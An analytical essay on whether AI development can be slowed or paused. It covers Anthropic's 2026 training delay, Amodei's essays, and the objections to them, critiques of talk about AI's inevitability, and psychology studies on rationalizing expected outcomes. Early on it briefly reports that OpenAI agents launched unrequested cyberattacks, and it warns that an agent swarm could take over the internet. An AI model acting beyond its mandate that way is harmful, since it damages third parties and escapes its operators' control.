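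Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had prompted it. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

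He called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller when compared with how fast Anthropic was working. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. That estimate came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and was of how fast Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks. If Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks of a year and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old speed. In reality, it delayed only one stage of work on one model.

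These pauses show that a company can stop for a while despite competition. Investors did not clearly object, either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it went public, though other news may have moved them. The pauses are much weaker evidence against the claim that no single company could prevent advanced AI, because neither company was trying to prevent it and neither pause bound anyone else.

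### Whether Amodei reversed his position

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

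Amodei called his remedy "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter by AI company employees. He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He compared these outsiders to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff. He also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

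Amodei still thought that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter had made little sense. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about such risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, he argued, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would not have needed to argue about when to slow down if slowing down were impossible.

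His wording in the three essays of 2026 changed as follows:

| Essay | On stopping | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | "fundamentally untenable" | Substantial slowing is untenable too, but "slight moderation" is possible |
| Amodei, September | Pacing "does not mean halting model training" | "We must slow the pace" |
| Amodei, November | "both infeasible and undesirable" | "slow down enough to navigate it safely" |

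Amodei has not reversed his position on stopping AI development. His position on slowing it down is arguably consistent too, because his January essay already contained part of the September plan. In January, he wanted common rules for companies in democracies and proposed chip controls that he still supports.

But in January he also thought a substantial slowdown could not work even if those companies made it "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree". In September he asked for that kind of agreement. An extra year or two is also hard to call "slight" when he thinks the danger could become enormous in six to twelve months. So he did reverse his position on slowing down, though not on stopping.

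In November Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. All three are reasons a pause would be undesirable. The first comes closest to showing that a pause is infeasible, but it shows only that pausing while those states continued would be dangerous. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, which assumes that the company can stop.

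In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, his real obstacle to a pause is rivalry, which diplomacy might remove. Otherwise, he opposes a pause because he wants the technology, and whether a pause is feasible hardly affects his conclusion.

### Objections from Zuckerberg, Huang and the US government

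Altman and Musk supported the September essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

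According to TimesLIVE, Mark Zuckerberg objected to an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. He therefore accepts that companies can slow down and denies only that they need to do it together.

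Each company's own interest is a weak safeguard because a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A court can order damages only after the harm, and a company can pay no more than it has. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei says that regulation should supplement liability and that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. His industry's record gives this some support. Zvi reports that AI companies have given outside evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

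Jensen Huang wants the authorities to apply existing law on cybersecurity and damages before they write new laws. Even if he is right that AI will not end the world by 2030, that doesn't address Amodei's worry about an attack on the internet that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Liability law would be of limited use after such an attack, since few companies could pay the damages.

The American government has two objections. Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a technology conference and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to The Indian Express. He then repeated his argument that a slowdown would help China. These objections need separate answers, because someone could take the danger seriously and still think that losing to China would be worse. The incidents at OpenAI are evidence that loss of control on a small scale is not a hoax, but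 they do not show that AI could take over the world.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits the company. His accusation is a good reason to be careful about who writes limits on AI, but it is irrelevant to whether those limits would slow AI down.

Amodei responds to the concern about China by arguing that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. But Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two. That is more time than the current lead provides, so his plan needs either much stronger chip controls to lengthen the lead or China's cooperation.

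Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the gap is wider still, because making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States do the following:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
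3. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

This answers the objection about China better than an unconditional promise to stop, because the United States could resume development. But its lead would shrink during the talks, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could prolong them.

Official Chinese reactions are only slightly encouraging. In an editorial, the state-backed Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, said that Chinese developers may not yet be advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies report, and should keep building more powerful models. This suggests that Chinese companies might worry more once their models improve, but by then the American lead might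 be smaller.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also backed calls for a pause, so not every government shares Trump's refusal.

### How the belief can confirm itself

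In his January essay, quoted by thezvi, Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI down could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

Suppose 100 people are thinking about joining a campaign for a law to slow AI. The campaign will succeed if at least 30 of them join and fail otherwise. None of them knows how many others will join, and each joins only if she puts the chance of success above 20%. Forty of them put it at 30%, and the other sixty put it at 10%. The forty join, and the campaign succeeds.

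Now suppose that before anyone decides, a well-known executive announces that advanced AI is inevitable. The forty hopeful people lower their estimate to 15%. That is below 20%, so none of them joins. The other sixty were never going to join, so the campaign has no members instead of 40. It fails, and the executive appears to have been right. But his claim was false when he made it, because the campaign would have succeeded if he had said nothing.

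Nobody in the example has to become a fatalist. The forty still think there is a 15% chance of success, and each of them follows the same rule as before. A fairly small loss of confidence is enough to stop people from acting if it takes them below the level they require. If the announcement had lowered their estimate only to 25%, all forty would still have joined.

The campaign needs thirty of its forty members to succeed, so the executive can stop it by discouraging eleven of them. If more people had been hopeful at the start, he would have had to discourage more.

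Hope can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Suppose the campaign needs 50 members instead of 30. If only the forty hopeful people join, the campaign fails. If a speaker persuades ten of the sixty doubters that the chance of success is 25%, they join as well, and the campaign succeeds.

The executive's announcement is not self-fulfilling if no number of members would be enough for the campaign to succeed. Suppose a foreign government would build advanced AI even if all 100 people joined. The announcement would still reduce membership from 40 to 0, but it would not change the outcome, and his claim would have been true from the start. The announcement is also not self-fulfilling if enough people join for reasons other than the chance of success, such as thinking it would be wrong to stand aside. If 30 of the 40 felt that way, the campaign would still succeed.

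Knowing only that nobody joined the campaign and that advanced AI arrived isn't enough to tell whether the claim of inevitability was true all along or came true because people believed it. That depends on what the campaign could have achieved with 40 members, and cases in which people did try to hold back a technology are better evidence of that.

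## The case that talk of inevitability serves those who build AI

If an executive's claim that AI is inevitable can sink a campaign for a law that would slow his company, the company benefits whether or not he intended that. Many critics of the industry think he does intend it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief 187* calls the claim a business strategy rather than an analysis. Humbert's *AI is not inevitable* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who called it "a bid to steal our agency" in a podcast.

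The accusation combines three claims: that companies benefit when people think AI is inevitable, that their leaders call it inevitable for that reason, and that audiences believe them. Someone could accept that companies benefit but doubt that their leaders are insincere or that audiences believe them.

### How the argument works

Critics argue that talk of inevitability shifts the discussion from whether anyone should build advanced AI to who should build it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's founders went straight from the difficulty of stopping superintelligence to "So we have to get it right". The same year, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI could either give people time to get used to its technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, calls this a false dichotomy. Altman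 may only have meant to defend gradual release, but he left out the option of not building the system.

Once people are discussing who should build AI, a company can present itself as the safest candidate. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Both writers use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building AI, without marking the change. Barkett argues that a company doesn't need to call itself indispensable if it describes a future that nobody can reach without it.

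Talk of inevitability can make people who object look unrealistic, or even callous. In his essay, Amodei predicts cures for most diseases, and Barkett thinks such promises shift the burden of proof, because a critic has to explain why sick people should wait. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite a blunter example from the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses people who urge caution as "Luddites" or "communists" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

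Even if somebody is certain to build advanced AI, a careful company could make disaster more likely by joining the race. Suppose ten companies are equally likely to get there first, and each would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it did. An eleventh company then joins, which is just as likely to win but has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The overall chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 19%. But a new rival may also make the others hurry. If their risk rises from 20% to 22%, the overall chance rises to about 21%. The careful company's leaders therefore cannot justify joining just by saying that somebody will build AI anyway. They would also have to show that they are not speeding up the race.

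### The 44 texts by and about OpenAI

Nieborg and colleagues examined how OpenAI talks about AGI. The 44 texts they studied included articles in The Atlantic, the New Yorker and Wired, podcasts such as Joe Rogan's and Lex Fridman's, OpenAI's blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, patents and court papers. They concluded that OpenAI's leaders want the company to be both AGI's creator and its gatekeeper.

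Nieborg and colleagues found several hopes and fears in these texts that do not fit together well. OpenAI's leaders warn of a new Cold War with China and of superintelligence, but they also promise that AI will solve global problems. They present OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, as neutral infrastructure for a free market, although the company manages that infrastructure and charges for it. Nieborg and colleagues argue that the mixture works because OpenAI describes each problem in a way that makes OpenAI the solution. In January 2025, for example, the company claimed that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and would go to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it.

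OpenAI has also asked governments to regulate it, which seems to count against the accusation. Nieborg and colleagues reply that it wants "self-beneficial constraints", meaning rules that suit its business. The evidence for this is mixed. The inspections that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 would have covered the company's own projects but not small ones, and a company trying to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. But rules aimed at a future superintelligence would not have affected ChatGPT.

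The study is a short conference paper, and its authors do not explain how they chose the texts or sorted what they found, so another team could not easily check the result. They also combined what OpenAI's leaders said with what journalists wrote about them, and looked at no other company. When they call the inevitability of AI "an object of desire", they are interpreting motives, and other readers of the same texts could reasonably disagree.

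Barkett's study partly makes up for the missing comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have reason to sound different, yet he found the same rhetorical moves in both essays. He infers that this way of writing comes at least partly from running a leading AI company, not just from the writer's personality. However, two essays are a small sample, and some of his readings are strained. Altman wrote that the path to the next age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett takes "path" to imply that the destination exists whatever people choose, but "human will" suggests that it depends on their choices. In the passage where Barkett thinks Amodei states inevitability most directly, Amodei is saying that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, not that AI is bound to arrive.

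### AI Now on the mythology of AGI

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, focuses more on how the idea of AGI benefits the whole industry. Its *2025 Landscape Report* (2025) describes a "mythology" around AGI and states that there are alternatives to the industry's path.

The institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments" because it is vague and supposedly all-powerful. Nobody can weigh a technology's harms against limitless benefits. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed data centres' damage to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, building more data centres is the best hope, because AGI might solve the problem. Yet there is little agreement on what AGI is. Amodei writes of geniuses in a data centre, while OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to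 define AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

The AI Now Institute names several groups that benefit:

- Companies can keep raising money for computing power, which strengthens the few that already have the most.
- Governments get an excuse not to deal with the harm that existing systems do.
- Technical experts gain authority in fields they know little about, at the expense of people such as nurses, who could say whether a tool helps their patients.

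It also offers a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. The episode shows that the promise of powerful AI and fear of a foreign rival can raise a great deal of money without producing the AI, but it is poor evidence about whether today's far larger effort will fail too.

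AI Now makes two independent arguments. The first is that AGI is not close, for which it cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey dates from March 2025, before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei in 2026, so it is weak evidence of how close AGI is now. The second is that people affected by AI should help decide how organisations use it. This argument is stronger, because a nurse should have a say in the tools used on her ward even if AGI arrives next year.

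### Different views of technological history

Fisher and Severini have a less accusing explanation for the industry's confidence. They think people disagree about AGI largely because they have different views of how technology has developed in the past. The disagreement comes down to three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

1. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could people recognise it?
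2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation keep speeding up, hold steady or stall?

People made confident predictions about technological progress long before AI existed. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, more carefully, accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks a steeper curve always follows. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one S-curve for endless growth. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising.

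Expert surveys have the same problem. In his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys to estimate when machines would match people. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys. People who attend such conferences probably already take AGI seriously.

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. That seems too strict for a claim of inevitability. Such a claim sets no date, and steady progress could also lead to AGI, though later. But the claim also requires that nobody stop the builders, and past progress can't show that nobody will.

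They add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The belief discouraged opponents in the earlier example of the campaign, but here it encourages builders, because a company that is sure someone will build AGI has a strong reason to get there first. A company could act on this belief without trying to deceive anybody.

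### Self-interest and truth

A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true, just as a dentist who earns money from fillings may be right that a tooth needs one. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger of extinction, makes this point about warnings. It says that arguing about executives' schemes cannot settle whether AI will kill everyone. Likewise, the arguments for inevitability from value, falling costs and rivalry would be just as strong or weak if they came from someone with nothing to gain.

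Critics can reply that a speaker's interests affect how credible he is. If an executive would call AI inevitable whether or not it was, his saying so is no evidence either way, and listeners should look for someone without a stake. Barkett points out that such a person is hard to find, because few people outside a handful of companies understand what the newest systems can do.

Some of those who accuse AI builders of self-interest have financial interests of their own. *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026) argues that the AI giants need people to fear for their jobs, but Stout runs an AI company himself. Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect them from competition. He invests in AI and may profit from less regulation.

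Many critics' arguments hold even if the claim of inevitability is partly right. Bailey and Mansouri (2025), of the University of Birmingham, concede that an unfettered rollout of AI is currently the most likely outcome but deny that it is inevitable. They point to Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 and won a commitment from the studios not to replace script writing with AI. The strike limited how studios could use AI but did not slow its development.

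### Whether the speakers believe it

Some evidence suggests that AI industry leaders believe what they say about inevitability. In a private email in 2015, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. OpenAI did not yet exist, so he had no product to advertise. But he still had something to gain, because he wanted Musk's support for what he called a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to court documents described by the business news site CTech.

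Helen Toner is a better witness because she had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, having sat on its board and taken part in its decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. She later told Congress that outsiders often treat AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport writes that he does not believe in superintelligence, but that after talking to people connected to the companies, he came to think that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their more irresponsible behaviour.

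In 2017, while considering whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company, Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) quotes another entry from the diary, which became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company: "It would be nice to be making the billions." The entries show that Brockman wanted to be rich, but not that he doubted what he said in public about AI. Wanting the money may even make such claims easier to believe.

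Barkett replies that he isn't accusing anyone of bad faith. In his view, an executive can write this way sincerely and still increase his company's authority. Fisher and Severini have even more reason to worry about sincere leaders. An executive who only pretended that AGI was inevitable might slow down once the pretence stopped being useful, but one who believed it would keep racing. The claim that companies benefit from talk of inevitability therefore survives the objection, but these replies do not support the further claim, made by Nieborg and colleagues and the Montreal institute, that the talk is a strategy.

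### Warnings of catastrophe

The profits of AI companies can't explain all talk of inevitability, because some people who want to stop AI sound much the same. Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in Andreessen's manifesto, in a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised communities. Andreessen expects free markets and technology to bring prosperity, MIRI expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments act, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

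Oldenburg and Papyshev's description of MIRI's text as fatalistic seems too strong. MIRI asks governments to create an international "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome. DAIR also insists that people can refuse to build harmful systems. Both are warning about what will happen if people do nothing. Still, a reader who thinks an international agreement is hopeless may conclude from MIRI's text only that extinction is certain.

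AI Now replies that warnings of catastrophe help the industry anyway. It calls the promise of AGI and the fear of it "twin myths", because both make AI look powerful and worth investing in, and both encourage a race with China. AlgorithmWatch adds in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that executives use distant threats to draw attention away from present harm. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a warning of human extinction. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people saw the post as either a blunder or a way of marketing the company through fear, with its initial public offering expected within weeks. But influential figures such as Geoffrey Hinton had been giving similar warnings for years.

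OpenAI's history gives AI Now's reply some support. When the company launched in 2015, it stressed how much damage human-level AI could do, and it then did more than most to bring such AI closer. But Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, dismisses such warnings, and he would be expected to give them too if they were mainly good advertising. A warning may attract investors and also lead to a law that costs the company money, and AI Now does not measure which effect is larger.

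### What audiences came to believe

The critics have the least evidence about how audiences respond. A researcher who reads an essay closely can show what the writer said and left out, but not whether readers changed their minds. Barkett acknowledges this, and Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers. Bailey and Mansouri refer to a "widespread sense of inevitability" without measuring it. Other researchers have begun to measure similar attitudes, including "AI resignation" among German students.

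Leach comes closest to filling the gap, because she studied some of the speakers and their listeners together. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and grouped the statements by theme. One theme was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back. Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's way of thinking.

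The order of the hearings weakens this example. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the image from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from other executives or thought of it himself.

Leach also quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, as saying that he did not expect companies to pause AI development, because they were in a gold rush with few law enforcers. She thinks a belief in inevitability led him to rule out laws that would slow AI down. But he did not say a pause was impossible, and a rush with so little enforcement is a good reason to write laws. He had also heard testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

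She makes a better point about an apparent contradiction in the industry's testimony. Its representatives called AI unstoppable but also suggested that strict rules would hold it back. Both statements can be true if strict American rules would only drive the work abroad. In that case, "inevitable" means only that the United States could not prevent AI on its own.

Critics could also reply that companies don't need to persuade the general public, since a few hundred investors and legislators may be enough. Investors have already put enormous sums into AI, but they may have done so because of the products or the revenue rather than talk of inevitability. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar people who had and had not heard the claim.

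## How believing an outcome certain changes the will to oppose it

Psychologists have studied how the perceived likelihood of an outcome affects people's attitudes to it, using elections, tuition fees and driving laws. They tell some people that an outcome is likely or certain, tell others that it is unlikely or still open, and ask both groups how they feel about it. Opposition seems to weaken in some conditions when people believe an outcome is certain, but it can strengthen when they believe the outcome is only likely.

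Suppose a city council announces that it will definitely build a new runway. One resident still hates the idea but decides that protesting is pointless. Her efficacy belief, the belief that she can bring about a result by acting alone or with others, has fallen. Her neighbour starts thinking about the jobs the runway will bring and minds it less. This is rationalization, coming to like an outcome more because it seems certain or has already happened. A woman across the road hears nobody complaining and wrongly concludes that hardly anyone else objects. A man at the end of the street is furious that nobody asked him and joins a protest. This is reactance, wanting a thing more, or opposing a limit harder, because one's freedom is threatened.

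Two residents might stop protesting against a runway for different reasons. One is a woman who has given up but likes the runway no more than before, and the other is her neighbour, who has come to like it more. A poll on whether residents want the runway would miss the change in her, and a count of protesters would not show the difference between them. Most experiments on certainty have measured opinions rather than actions, so they are better evidence about people whose opinions change, as his did, than about people who give up.

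### Rationalizing an outcome before it happens

In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire began with one of five forecasts from a supposed group of expert analysts, ranging from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51% to 43% win for George W. Bush. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

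Republicans rated Gore more desirable when the forecast favoured him, and Democrats rated him less desirable when it favoured Bush. Kay and his colleagues call these "sweet lemon" and "sour grapes" rationalizations. The 88 people who supported neither party showed no significant change. This is evidence against a simple bandwagon effect, in which undecided people come to prefer whoever is winning, and suggests that people rationalize only outcomes they care about.

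The forecast mattered much less than party loyalty. The paper's statistics imply that the forecast accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush that the other factors did not explain, and 6% for Gore. The equivalent figures for party were 42% and 39%. The evidence that Democrats warmed to Bush was weak (p = 0.07), and the test statistic printed beside that p value does not match it.

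People can also learn from a forecast of votes what other voters think, which might change their minds by itself. Kay and his colleagues therefore ran a second study in which the outcome did not depend on public opinion. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small change in tuition fees over the next three years. Some students read about an increase and others about a decrease. Students rated a large change as more desirable the likelier it was, whether fees were going up or down, but likelihood made no difference to how they rated a small one.

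Students told that a large increase was 80% likely still did not want to pay more, but they disliked the increase less than students told it was unlikely. The stated odds only partly convinced people. A separate group of 183 students read the same statements and rated how likely the change was on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.26 for a stated chance of 20% and 6.00 for 80%. So rationalization apparently began well short of certainty. But neither study measured whether anyone did less to prevent the outcome, and a Republican who minds Gore slightly less may still vote against him.

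Researchers need experiments to test whether expecting an outcome changes people's will to oppose it, because what people want also affects what they expect. Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024) found that 87% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats expected their own candidate to win that year's presidential election. Similarly, if a survey found that people who expect AI to succeed also like it more, the reason could be that liking AI leads them to expect its success.

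Attempts to find rationalization have had mixed results. Kay and his colleagues report that an earlier study by McGuire and McGuire (1991) found none. They suggest that its events, such as higher ticket prices for sports matches, were too trivial for students to care about. The tuition results fit that explanation, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment by Kay and his colleagues.

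Kay and his colleagues drew on three theories, one of which was cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* describes a repeat of a classic experiment on this theory, in which 39 laboratories in 19 countries asked 4,898 people to write essays. Some argued against their own views, either by choice or under instruction. The theory predicts that people who chose to write such an essay will shift towards its position more than people who had to. Attitudes did shift, but having a choice made no difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. This weakens the usual explanation for attitude change but doesn't directly contradict Kay's findings, which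 concern outcomes that people did not choose.

### When a restriction leaves a way out

Research on reactance had long suggested that restrictions make people more resistant. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons noted in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that those people could still have bought the record in a shop. The researchers proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and react against it when they have some chance of escaping it.

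They first tested this on 76 undergraduates, all of whom read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing else. Others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect, or that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. The results below are standardised regression coefficients, in which a positive number means more support for lower limits than among students who had read about no law:

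| | Law certain | Law probable |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Frequent drivers | 0.41 | −0.40 |

The −0.18 figure is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.06). Students who seldom drove showed neither effect, which again suggests that people have to be personally affected for either to occur.

A law that is certain to pass might also seem better because nobody appears to be objecting. To rule this out, Laurin and her colleagues ran a second study, in which 258 American adults read about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, set in the United States for half of them and in India for the other half. If people were simply inferring that a certain ban must be a good one, the country should not have mattered. But those who read that the ban was certain in the United States attached less importance to using a phone while driving than those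 who read that it was certain in India. When the American ban was uncertain, participants attached more importance to it, and a small chance that officials would reject the ban had about the same effect as a reasonable chance.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction is pointless if people can do nothing about it, but that if they have a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates them to fight.

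These results are hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which students minded a large increase less when its stated likelihood rose to 80%, even though that left a one-in-five chance it would not happen. One possible reason is that a fee increase costs money but does not forbid anything. Another is that Kay and his colleagues did not include a comparison group that read nothing about tuition. Reading about an increase may have made all the students who faced one more hostile to it, but those told 80% less so than the others.

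The studies by Laurin and her colleagues were also small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second, and effects found in groups that small often shrink when other researchers repeat the work. They too seem to lack a published direct replication. *Turning Restriction Into Change* (Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues, 2019), the closest related test, found no such pattern. The researchers told 109 students in Salzburg that taking part in a scheme to make their university greener would be compulsory, compulsory for a six-month trial, or voluntary. The three groups did not differ significantly in reactance. This is only weak evidence against Laurin's theory, because the sample was small and a trial period differs from a rule that may never take effect.

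There is better evidence that restrictions provoke reactance than that people stop resisting once they see no escape. In an experiment on about 100 people, *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* found that those facing a restriction reported 0.92 or 1.26 standard deviations more reactance than those who were not, depending on how the message was worded. Reactance can also spread beyond the rule that caused it. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that anger at compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could lower people's intention to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures.

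### Whether the outcome has to arrive

In the experiments on speed limits and phones, the law had not yet taken effect, so being certain of it was enough to change people's attitudes. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) studied three changes that people knew were coming, to examine whether the moment when an outcome becomes real has its own effect.

San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban took effect and 50 just after, and the later group viewed it more favourably. The samples are so small, and the two groups so loosely matched, that this result is weak evidence by itself.

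In 2015 Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in those places, then asked again, reaching 127 of them two days before the ban and 121 two days after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the smokers she reached just before the ban did not change their answers, but those she reached after it gave lower estimates of their past smoking there than they had the first time. They seem to have adjusted their memories so that the ban would feel like less of a loss.

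In her largest study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017, and within three days of Donald Trump's inauguration that month. It was the only study whose design and analysis she had registered in advance. After the ceremony, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative. Attitudes also improved among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

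Hardly anyone in mid-January can have doubted that Trump would take office, so growing certainty does not explain the change well. His taking office seems to have had an effect of its own. But the first survey took place a month after the election, so it could not measure how much people had already adjusted to his win. Laurin thinks that people rationalize outcomes they expect, and do so more once those outcomes happen.

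Larger studies also indicate that reactance depends on whether a measure has already taken effect. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, combined survey data on 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on another 4,629. According to a university press release (Becker, 2025), the surveys covered smoking bans at work in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, British and German participants gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate or a meat tax. Half read that the measure was about to take effect, and half that it had been in place for a year. Reactance was stronger towards the planned measures.

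Granulo and his colleagues found that people facing a new rule concentrate on what they personally will lose, while people living under it think more about what society gains. They think this shift helps explain why people object less once a rule is in force, and that people are not simply consoling themselves. When the researchers described the gains to society before a rule took effect, people objected less. If the same is true of AI, its arrival would not reduce opposition unless its benefits to society became apparent. The British Psychological Society's *unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that the study did not account for trust in government, which might affect how people respond.

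The size of the shift in opinion also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but that opinion shifted less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage.

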